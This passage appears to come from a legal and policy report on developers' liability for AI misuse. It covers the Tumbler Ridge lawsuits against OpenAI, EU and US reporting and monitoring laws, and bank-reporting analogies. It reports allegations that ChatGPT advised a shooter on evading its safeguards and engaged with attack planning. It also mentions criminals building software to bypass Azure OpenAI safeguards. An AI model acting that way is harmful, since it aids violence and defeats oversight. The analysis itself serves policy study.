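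Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, asked Altman to have every message flagged in the past year reassessed under the new criteria for referral to the RCMP. The review would have made little difference to OpenAI's liability for Tumbler Ridge, but it could have uncovered other dangerous users whom OpenAI had not referred under the old threshold.

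Solomon and Altman also reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. That would address the plaintiffs' complaint that people concerned with the company's image made the decision. It would also let outsiders read more private conversations, most of them probably from users who posed no danger.

### Failing to warn and giving help

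A duty to warn normally requires a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim (see the discussion of *Tarasoff*). The plaintiffs can avoid that requirement by showing that ChatGPT added to the danger, and they can draw on the chat logs to argue that it did.

The plaintiffs allege that between June 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT treated more than 100 questions about explosives and gun modifications as routine. They also say it advised the shooter on how to avoid its safeguards and wrote scenes closely resembling the later attack. ChatGPT's last message came on the day of the shooting, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing", according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

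OpenAI replied in its motion of 6 December that ChatGPT had declined more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and urged her to seek professional help in more than 500 messages. These refusals support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards often worked. But account monitoring is supposed to catch patterns like a long series of refusals. If many of the refusals came from the second account, the plaintiffs can ask why nobody at OpenAI looked at it.

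OpenAI also pointed out that more than 10,000 messages mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff. This would be a strong answer to a claim that OpenAI should have warned the victims, because it had no way to know who they were. It is weaker against a claim that OpenAI should have called the police, who could have visited the user without knowing the target.

These figures may matter little at this stage. When a defendant moves to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then give them a remedy. The judge usually ignores the defendant's evidence, but may look at the rest of a document the complaint quotes, which could include the chat logs. A decision to let the cases continue would therefore not mean the judge believed the allegations.

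Aiding and abetting is harder to prove than negligence because the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI knew about the wrongdoing and gave it substantial help or encouragement. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against social media companies over an attack by the Islamic State group. The companies had allegedly known that the group used their platforms and had done too little to remove it, but the court held that this was not the conscious and culpable participation the claim required. The case concerned a federal terrorism statute, so a court applying state law need not follow it, but it is an obvious precedent for OpenAI to cite.

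The plaintiffs could answer that those platforms mostly carried other people's posts, while ChatGPT composed its replies for one particular user. Proving that OpenAI knew is a bigger problem for them. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but if OpenAI is right, no employee had seen the second account's conversations. The plaintiffs would have to argue that staff had learned enough from the first account, or persuade a court that OpenAI knew whatever ChatGPT had processed.

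### Would a referral have stopped the attack?

Even if OpenAI should have called the police, the plaintiffs must show that a call would probably have prevented the shooting. According to the lawsuit, local police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms.

The plaintiffs argue that officers with this history with the shooter might have recognised the need to intervene. The same history could help OpenAI, because it shows that the police had far more power to act than a software company and still did not prevent the attack. But the officers had presumably not seen the conversations that OpenAI's reviewers read.

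Causation is difficult here because a referral would have had to lead to several other events. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the police would have investigated, an 80% chance that they would then have removed her access to guns, and a 75% chance that this would have prevented the attack. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is only 48%, just short of the more than 50% that the plaintiffs need. If the earlier visits made an investigation 90% likely, the result would rise to 54%. (These figures are invented and the calculation is original.)

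This problem is less serious for the claim that ChatGPT helped the shooter. If its advice made the attack deadlier, for instance, the plaintiffs would not need to predict what the police would have done. But they would have to show which advice she used, and OpenAI could reply that she would have found the same information elsewhere.

### A duty to act and a duty to look

A developer can fail by ignoring a threat it has found or by not looking for threats. The Tumbler Ridge cases involve both, because OpenAI's staff reviewed the first account, but the company says they did not know about the second.

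Another case depends more heavily on whether a developer has a duty to monitor for misuse. The widow of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

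| Situation | What OpenAI says it knew | Duty the victims would need, apart from any claim that ChatGPT helped |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, first account | Reviewers had read the flagged conversations but found no credible and imminent planning | To act on a known danger |
| Tumbler Ridge, second account | Nothing before the shooting | To look for a banned user's return |
| Florida State University | It could not have known of the plan | To look for signs of an attack |

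OpenAI cannot use its Florida defence in the same form for the first Tumbler Ridge account, because its staff had judged the conversations serious enough to ban the account. It can still argue that knowing about violent conversations is different from knowing about a planned attack, and that neither creates a duty.

The second account may be a more promising basis for a duty to look than the Florida case. OpenAI would only have had to check whether someone it had banned for discussing gun violence had returned, without searching millions of strangers' conversations. The plaintiffs say she returned on the same device. Matching devices takes fairly few resources, although it can misidentify people who share a computer. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was improving its detection of repeat violators. If a court found that reasonable care required such checks, developers would have to keep watching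 for banned users after closing their accounts.

A duty that applied only to known threats would be easier for courts to define. But it would strengthen developers' incentive not to look for misuse, because the plaintiffs' clearest evidence of what OpenAI knew came from the company's own review of the first account.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Canada had considered keeping some users off chatbots altogether. CIPPIC objects that restricting access would not establish what companies should do when their systems detect alarming behaviour by a user of any age.

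Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for allegedly marketing ChatGPT as safe without warning users of its dangers, and its attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting. The lawsuit concerns what OpenAI told its own customers, so a victory might do little to establish what the company owes to strangers whom a customer attacks. The same is true of the many suits over self-harm or delusion, which involve no attacker.

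### The chat logs become public

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's conversations before the province sued, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI later asked the court to keep the logs sealed.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely refused on 3 December to keep the conversations secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley found no specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual access to court records. The media had already reported many of the conversations, and neither British Columbia nor the RCMP had asked for secrecy. Corley allowed the plaintiffs' request to withhold tactical advice about weapons and explosives, and ordered the release of the rest on 8 December.

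OpenAI had also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The ruling arose in a dispute about sealing and left open whether the Act can ever cover chatbots. Still, a provider that cites the Act as a reason for not reporting a threat may now have to explain why it applies.

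In practice, the order lets outsiders check some of the claims on both sides against the conversations themselves, for instance by comparing the plaintiffs' quotations with the replies around them. It does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The dispute over who rejected the referral cannot be settled from the logs, because it depends on OpenAI's internal messages and the testimony of its staff.

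Corley also wrote that a "central issue in these cases is ChatGPT's responses" to the shooter, who had identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems. The lawsuits are therefore likely to concern the model's answers as much as the failure to call the police.

### Free speech and the choice of court

OpenAI's December motion invokes the First Amendment and, according to NPR, relies on the company's users' "right to receive information and ideas". OpenAI has also raised free speech in the Florida case, where the widow says the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

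The defence fits claims over what ChatGPT wrote better than claims that OpenAI should have reported a credible threat. Holding OpenAI liable for ChatGPT's answers could lead developers to withhold lawful information from everyone. A duty to report threats would not directly stop anyone from receiving information, although users might ask fewer questions if they feared the company would report them.

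Past rulings support arguments on both sides. In *Garcia*, the chatbot case mentioned earlier, the judge let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and ChatGPT has many lawful uses.

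In early September, OpenAI also asked the judge to send the lawsuits to Canada because the witnesses and much of the evidence on causation are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot summon them. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that the cases would overlap with Canada's examination of "its own institutions and policy choices". Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by 18 September.

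There are good arguments for either location. The police officers, doctors and teachers who dealt with the shooter are in Canada, while the people who decided against a referral work for a company based in San Francisco. British Columbia's decision to sue in California makes it harder to argue that the province's interests require a Canadian court.

Moving the cases to Canada could affect their outcome as well as the convenience of witnesses. Canadian courts are generally more cautious about liability for other people's crimes, as *Rankin's Garage* shows, and they cap damages for pain and suffering. Even if the cases stay in California, the judge may have to decide whether Canadian law governs some of the claims.

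The hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is scheduled for 11 February 2027, a year and a day after the shooting. Corley could dismiss the claims about the police referral and let the claims about ChatGPT's answers continue, or the reverse. Developers would probably learn more from such a split than from a single ruling for either side. If only the claims about ChatGPT's answers survived, developers would have a strong reason to improve their safeguards but less reason to improve their procedures for calling the police.

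### Suing the attackers

Companies can also use what their monitoring finds to sue the people who misuse their systems. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used API keys stolen from customers to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. It also alleged that they had built software to get around the safeguards and sold access to others who wanted to make harmful images.

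The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the network had produced sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Its claims relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Because Microsoft alleged that the defendants had broken into its service, it did not need to prove any of the duties at issue in Tumbler Ridge.

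A suit like this can shut down an attacker's infrastructure and help identify the people behind it, which banning a stolen key cannot do. It also gives providers a reason to keep good logs, since the logs support their own claims. But Microsoft sued over the abuse of its service, and the people in the images were not plaintiffs. They would find it difficult to win damages from defendants in several countries.

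## What AI and product laws require after release

The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases has to decide from general legal principles whether OpenAI should have reported a dangerous user. Legislatures can settle such questions in advance. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws on what AI companies must do after releasing a model, and Canada's government has proposed one. These laws contain four different kinds of duty:

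- Monitoring a system means checking that it still works safely, for instance by measuring how often its filters fail.
- Monitoring users means looking for people who misuse the system.
- Reporting an incident means telling a regulator about harm or a security failure.
- Reporting a person means telling the police, or a possible victim, about someone who seems dangerous.

A company can do one of these well and neglect the others. The developer in the water plant example could have measured its filters' average performance every week and still missed the attacker who probed them for two weeks.

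The text of these laws is good evidence only of what companies must do. Most of the laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether companies comply or whether compliance prevents attacks.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act (2024) has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, policing or running a water supply. The Act calls the company responsible for a system its "provider", which is normally the company that sells it under its own name. If a travel firm built another company's model into a booking assistant, the travel firm would be the provider of the assistant and the model's developer would be the provider of the model.

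The EU AI Act has separate requirements for accidents and attacks. According to *Article 15*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. They must also resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoning the training data or designing inputs to make the model err.

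That wording fits an intruder or someone who writes a prompt injection better than a paying customer who jailbreaks a model, because the customer has permission to use it. A regulator could answer that this permission does not extend to defeating the safeguards. The required level of protection is also unclear because, as Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, the Act demands robustness against manipulation without an operational definition of "robust".

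After release, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, the data must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the EU AI Act's requirements. These include resistance to attack, so a provider that ignored new jailbreaks would probably break the rule. But the duty is mainly to monitor the system, so the provider might comply by regularly testing it against known attacks, without examining any customer's account.

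None of this has much practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the delay applies to the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. The chapter on monitoring and incident reports was not postponed, so it formally began to apply in August 2026, but it probably has no high-risk systems to cover until the definition applies.

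Even then, these rules will not cover most chatbots, because a system's classification depends largely on its intended use. If an attacker tampered with the AI that controls a water plant, the rules on high-risk systems would apply to that AI, but not to a general-purpose assistant that helped plan the sabotage.

### The most capable models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which already apply. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer of such a model to test it against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks (including those from its use), report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

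Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention jailbreaks or user accounts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act contains relatively little about malicious misuse, whereas its accompanying code of practice requires extensive prevention.

Independent experts drafted that code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), to help developers comply. Its chapter on safety and security covers risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers that sign it must make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, and must monitor their models after release to learn whether a risk has become unacceptable. Suggested methods include rewards for people who report weaknesses, searches of public forums and known malware, records of users who break the rules, and logging that protects privacy.

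Because these methods are only examples, a developer might be able to rely on rewards and forum searches without tracking users across sessions. This flexibility makes the code workable for open-weight models, whose developers can read forums but not users' prompts. It also leaves unclear whether the developer of a hosted model must review its logs.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. According to the European Parliament and Council, such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory has complied.

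The AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrections. According to Riegler and colleagues, it can also restrict a model's availability.

### A duty to correct misuse

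In January 2026, the Commission began investigating the social network X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, after manipulated sexual images linked to its AI tool Grok appeared there. Legislators then amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

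A company may not offer a system intended for that purpose. It also may not offer a general image generator without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and "correct observed or reported misuse". The company therefore has to act on what it learns after release, even if the system passed its tests beforehand.

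The text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but this standard is less strict than it sounds. In the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, the European Parliament and Council accept state-of-the-art measures that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such material, such as filters, refusal training and abuse detection. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a developer could meet a similar duty to keep repairing weaknesses.

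An organisation that uses an AI system violates the ban only if it tries to generate the prohibited material, so accidental generation is not a violation. The Act's rules for users do not cover private individuals acting for personal reasons, so prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law to pursue them.

For open-weight models, the recitals require only corrections that are reasonable given how the company released the system. If someone retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, the developer can argue that this was a significant technical change. Victims could reply, as they could under American product law, that the retraining took little effort.

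The ban does not apply to phishing or malware, but it shows that legislators can require a company to correct misuse without specifying how it must monitor its users.

### Europe's rule against general monitoring

A law that required companies to search every conversation for signs of crime could conflict with Article 8 of the DSA. That article rules out any general obligation on "intermediary services" to monitor the information they carry or store, or to actively look for illegal activity. These services include internet providers and hosting services, which store information that users supply.

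Chatbots do not fit this definition neatly, because the user supplies the prompt but the system produces the answer. Saved conversations, uploaded files and publicly shared chats look more like hosting. The Omnibus also provides for AI systems that qualify as very large online platforms or search engines, both of which the DSA treats as intermediaries. At least part of a popular chatbot service could therefore benefit from the rule.

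Governments can require more specific monitoring, even from intermediaries. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice refused to let a copyright society force a social network to filter everything its users stored. But in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), it allowed courts to order the removal of posts identical or equivalent to one already found illegal. By analogy, a law could probably require a company to block a known jailbreak or check whether a banned user has returned, but a duty to search everyone's conversations for signs of violence would be much harder to defend.

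The DSA lets companies monitor voluntarily, but data protection law limits what they may collect. It would also limit any monitoring law for chatbots that fell outside Article 8. The court in *Netlog* relied partly on users' right to data protection.

### Reporting incidents

Several laws require companies to report serious incidents to a public authority. The deadlines in the table start when the company learns of the incident or, under the code, when it learns that its model was involved.

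| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No practical effect until December 2027 or August 2028 |
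| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious security breaches such as theft of the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a security breach | In use, but voluntary |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Reporting rules in force since September 2026 |
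| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The AI Act's reporting rule for high-risk systems depends on the harm, not on intent, so an attack and an accident with the same result have the same deadline. Failed attacks require no report, however many there are. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, an organisation using a system must take over the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider, for example because it gets no answer within 24 hours.

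A provider that reports an incident must then investigate it. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before informing the authorities. A company that discovers a working jailbreak will want to block it within hours, since other attackers may already be using it. It can do so without waiting for permission, as long as it notifies the authorities first. Keeping a copy of the vulnerable version would let investigators study it later.

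The code also covers the period before an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants developers to track relevant information continuously, because early signs are scattered and easily lost. This partly counteracts the incentive to keep no logs. In November 2025, the Commission published a template for incident reports on models with systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

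The Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of software and connected devices, requires a report when an attacker exploits a vulnerability, even if nobody has yet suffered harm. That would give regulators earlier warning than the AI Act, but it is uncertain whether every jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. A prompt injection that lets an outsider steal a user's files fits the term much better than a reworded request that gets a chatbot to write a scam message.

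SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers catastrophic harm. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report certain incidents, including harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have met this threshold, and the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 probably would not have either.

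However large the harm, a cyberattack counts under this part of the law only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. For example, a developer would have to report an attack in which a model sabotaged a water plant by itself and made 60 people seriously ill, but the same harm might not qualify if a criminal directed every step.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) criticises safety laws for treating the model as responsible for its own failures and leaving out the people who prompt and deploy it. California's rule on cyberattacks supports that criticism, but it is less fair to the law as a whole, which also covers models that give people expert help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

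New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that dealt with attackers more directly. Harm caused by another person would have been attributed to the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the person's behaviour was reasonably foreseeable and better design or security could have prevented the harm. This was close to a negligence test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to model it on California's law.

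### Reporting dangerous people

Incident reports are filed after the first victim has been harmed, but Article 18 of the DSA requires hosting services to act earlier. If a host learns of information suggesting that someone has committed or is likely to commit a crime that threatens a person's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities.

Article 18 does not require the crime to be imminent, unlike the threshold that OpenAI says it applied to the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025. If European law had governed the case and treated ChatGPT as a host, the staff who reviewed the shooter's first account would have had to decide whether the conversations raised a suspicion that she was likely to attack someone. They might still have concluded that the conversations did not.

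The duty in Article 18 depends on what the host knows. Under Articles 8 and 18, European law can require a host to report a threat it has found but cannot impose a general duty to search for threats. Article 18 would not have covered the second Tumbler Ridge account, which OpenAI says it did not know about.

American law on chatbots currently focuses on danger to the user. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. A New York law requires reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts. Both laws in effect require companies to monitor what users write, but neither requires them to warn a stranger whom a user threatens.

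Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, includes crisis intervention protocols for cases involving violence as well as self-harm and suicide, according to Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*. Such a protocol could involve ending the conversation, showing a helpline number, alerting trained staff or notifying the police. Only a requirement to notify the police would be a duty to report a person. A helpline is unlikely to stop someone determined to attack a school, though it may save someone in despair.

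The US government has also obtained a commitment on reporting without a statute. When it lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, it attached conditions on detecting security risks and reporting malicious activity, according to Riegler and colleagues. An agreement like this can adapt to a new threat faster than a statute, but it applies to only one company, and outsiders have fewer ways to check compliance.

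### What a violation costs

The maximum penalties differ enormously. The table applies them to a developer with worldwide sales of €10 billion a year.

| Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Offering a system prohibited by the AI Act | €700 million (7% of sales) |
| Breaking the DSA | €600 million (6%) |
| Breaking the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems or general-purpose models | €300 million (3%) |
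| Failing to report an exploited vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act | €250 million (2.5%) |
| Breaking New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Breaking California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |

*Original calculation from the percentages in the EU laws.*

In the earlier example, reviewing logs cost a developer $2 million a year. If the developer promised in its California safety framework to review them and then did not, a single $1 million penalty would cost less than a year of reviews. The state could treat repeated failures as separate violations, and damage to the developer's reputation might be worse than the fine. Still, the penalty alone gives a large developer little reason to comply.

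EU fines could easily exceed the cost of monitoring, but the AI Office has to find the violation first. When it supervises a system whose developer also built the underlying model, it can inspect premises, copy records and question staff. It can also order the company to retain data, which makes it harder to delete logs once an investigation begins but can't recover records the company never kept.

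### Compensation from the maker of a defective product

These fines go to public authorities, and the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation. Victims can instead claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under rules from 1985, which do not clearly cover software. A hosted model released before that date could still come under the new directive if its developer later modifies it substantially.

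The directive expressly covers software, whether people install it or use it over the internet. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Singhal notes that the directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test protects bystanders better than the American one in the Oklahoma City fertiliser case, which was based on the buyer's expectations. A jailbroken model is not necessarily defective under this test. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by late 2025, so a court would have to decide how much resistance to jailbreaks the public can reasonably expect.

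Under Article 13, an attacker's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim if a defect in the model also helped to cause the harm. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The victim can claim the full amount from the developer, which can then try to recover some of it from the attacker. But the victim still has to prove that the defect contributed to the harm.

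Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for defects that arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if they still control the product and the defect comes from its software, an update or the lack of a necessary security update. A hosted model stays under its developer's control, so a jailbreak discovered after release and never fixed could make the model defective.

The directive gives developers a reason to monitor their systems, although it does not require them to. A developer that never looked for weaknesses cannot use its ignorance as a defence, though it might be able to in a negligence claim. In most EU countries, the developer can still avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

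Victims have a weaker claim over open-weight models. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer is not responsible if the product's owner fails to install a safety update, and an attacker would be unlikely to install one that restored the safeguards. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Whether this exemption covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its other services may depend on the details of the release.

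The rules on evidence reduce the advantage a company has from controlling the records. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, breaking them could help a victim win compensation. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given similar help in negligence claims, which national law still governs.

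The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Townspeople poisoned by an attack on a water plant could claim, but the town could not recover the cost of repairing the plant. Someone who lost their savings to an AI-written scam could not claim under the directive either, because it does not cover purely financial loss.

Developers may also argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. The comparison is plausible for a chatbot that only gives written instructions, but much weaker for an AI agent that breaks into a computer itself.

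### Federal proposals in the United States

SB 53 and the RAISE Act create no new right to compensation for people harmed by an attacker. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the company can still argue that a criminal was responsible.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring federal claims over defective design or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish information about the models' design and limits. Because this protection is aimed at professional errors, it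 would do little to settle who is liable when someone uses an AI system to commit a crime.

Congress could also pre-empt state law by passing a federal law that overrides it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal those laws.

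In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. If Congress adopted that wording, courts would have to decide whether "penalising" includes ordering a developer to compensate a victim. A narrow reading would block only fines and similar sanctions, but a broad one could also block future negligence claims like those over Tumbler Ridge, even against a developer that had ignored clear warnings.

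## Mandatory monitoring in other industries

Most AI laws are too new to have a record of results, but older American laws require companies in other industries to monitor and report. Banks look for suspicious payments, medical device makers track injuries and security flaws, and online services report child sexual abuse material. Official statistics and audits show that companies can carry out these duties and, less clearly, what the duties cost. This evidence cannot show that a similar duty would work for AI, because people tell chatbots far more than they tell their banks.

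### Banks must look for suspicious customers

Every American bank must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury under the current federal rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a report when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for instance, the money comes from crime. A bank can have reason to suspect a customer even if nobody checked the account, so it gains little by not looking. It must also run an anti-money-laundering programme, so in practice it has to search for suspicious transactions as well as report them.

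Banks also have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious. A customer who deposits $9,500 on five days in a row may be trying to avoid that report, much as an attacker splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. The pattern is visible only across several deposits, so the bank has to monitor the account over time.

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) received 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. It also received 21.5 million cash reports, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Banks and credit unions file only about half of the suspicious-activity reports, according to calendar-year figures in Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Casinos, money transmitters and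 other businesses file the rest.

It is much harder to say how many of these reports help anyone. Officials searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in the year, but a search may find nothing. In 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax authority's criminal investigators, a financial firm or other business had filed at least one report connected with the main suspect, but only 11.7% of cases began with a report. The reports seem more useful for building a case than for starting one. The Cato Institute (2026), a critic of the system, estimates that the tax authority ran 2,631 investigations in 2025, which would mean that about 308 of them began with a report.

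The FBI lists five programmes in which subjects of its investigations appeared in suspicious-activity reports. These reports total about 20,000, or 0.4% of a year's filings. The number of useful reports is at least this high, because many other agencies use them too. The FBI could link bank and cash reports to 39% of its active investigations into complex financial crime, but to only 15% of those into international terrorism.

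Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million cash transaction reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of these through FinCEN's portal, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The true share could be much higher, because agencies ran about 96% of their searches in 2025 through their own systems. FinCEN's annual review gives no such share for suspicious-activity reports. GAO has complained that the Justice Department gives too little feedback on how investigators use suspicious-activity reports, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*.

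The total cost is also unclear. A GAO study of 11 financial institutions found that reporting made up 28% of their compliance costs and identity checks another 29%, according to Reg Report's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). PolicyRisk's *Treasury Surveys Banks on Hidden Costs of Fighting Money Laundering* (2026) reports that the Treasury was still asking firms what they spend in 2026, 56 years after Congress passed the original law. If each suspicious-activity report took two hours to prepare, 4.8 million reports would take about 4,800 people a year of full-time work, not counting time spent on alerts that banks investigated and dismissed.

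Monitoring would be harder for a chatbot provider than for a bank. A bank has checked who its customer is, and each payment has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient. A chatbot provider may know little more about the user than an email address, and a conversation can be about anything.

Stolen money can also sometimes be recovered after the crime, whereas an AI provider that discovers a dangerous answer a day late cannot take it back. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $363 million in stolen funds to a FinCEN recovery programme. The programme's foreign partners froze half of that money, and $95.5 million went back to the victims.

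Information sharing might transfer to AI more easily than other parts of the banking system. Over 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information with each other about suspected money laundering and terrorism, and about 65,500 suspicious-activity reports in 2025 mentioned such sharing. AI developers could similarly warn each other about banned users, which would make it harder for an attacker to move to another model. But an innocent person banned by mistake from one service could then be banned from others too.

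### Safety rules that left out attackers

Medical device makers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year.

These triggers work poorly for security. A hacker may find a flaw in an insulin pump long before anyone exploits it to hurt a patient, and until then the pump works as designed. Qi and colleagues point out that the FDA already had rules on managing safety risks, yet in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. In 2022, Congress made this a legal requirement.

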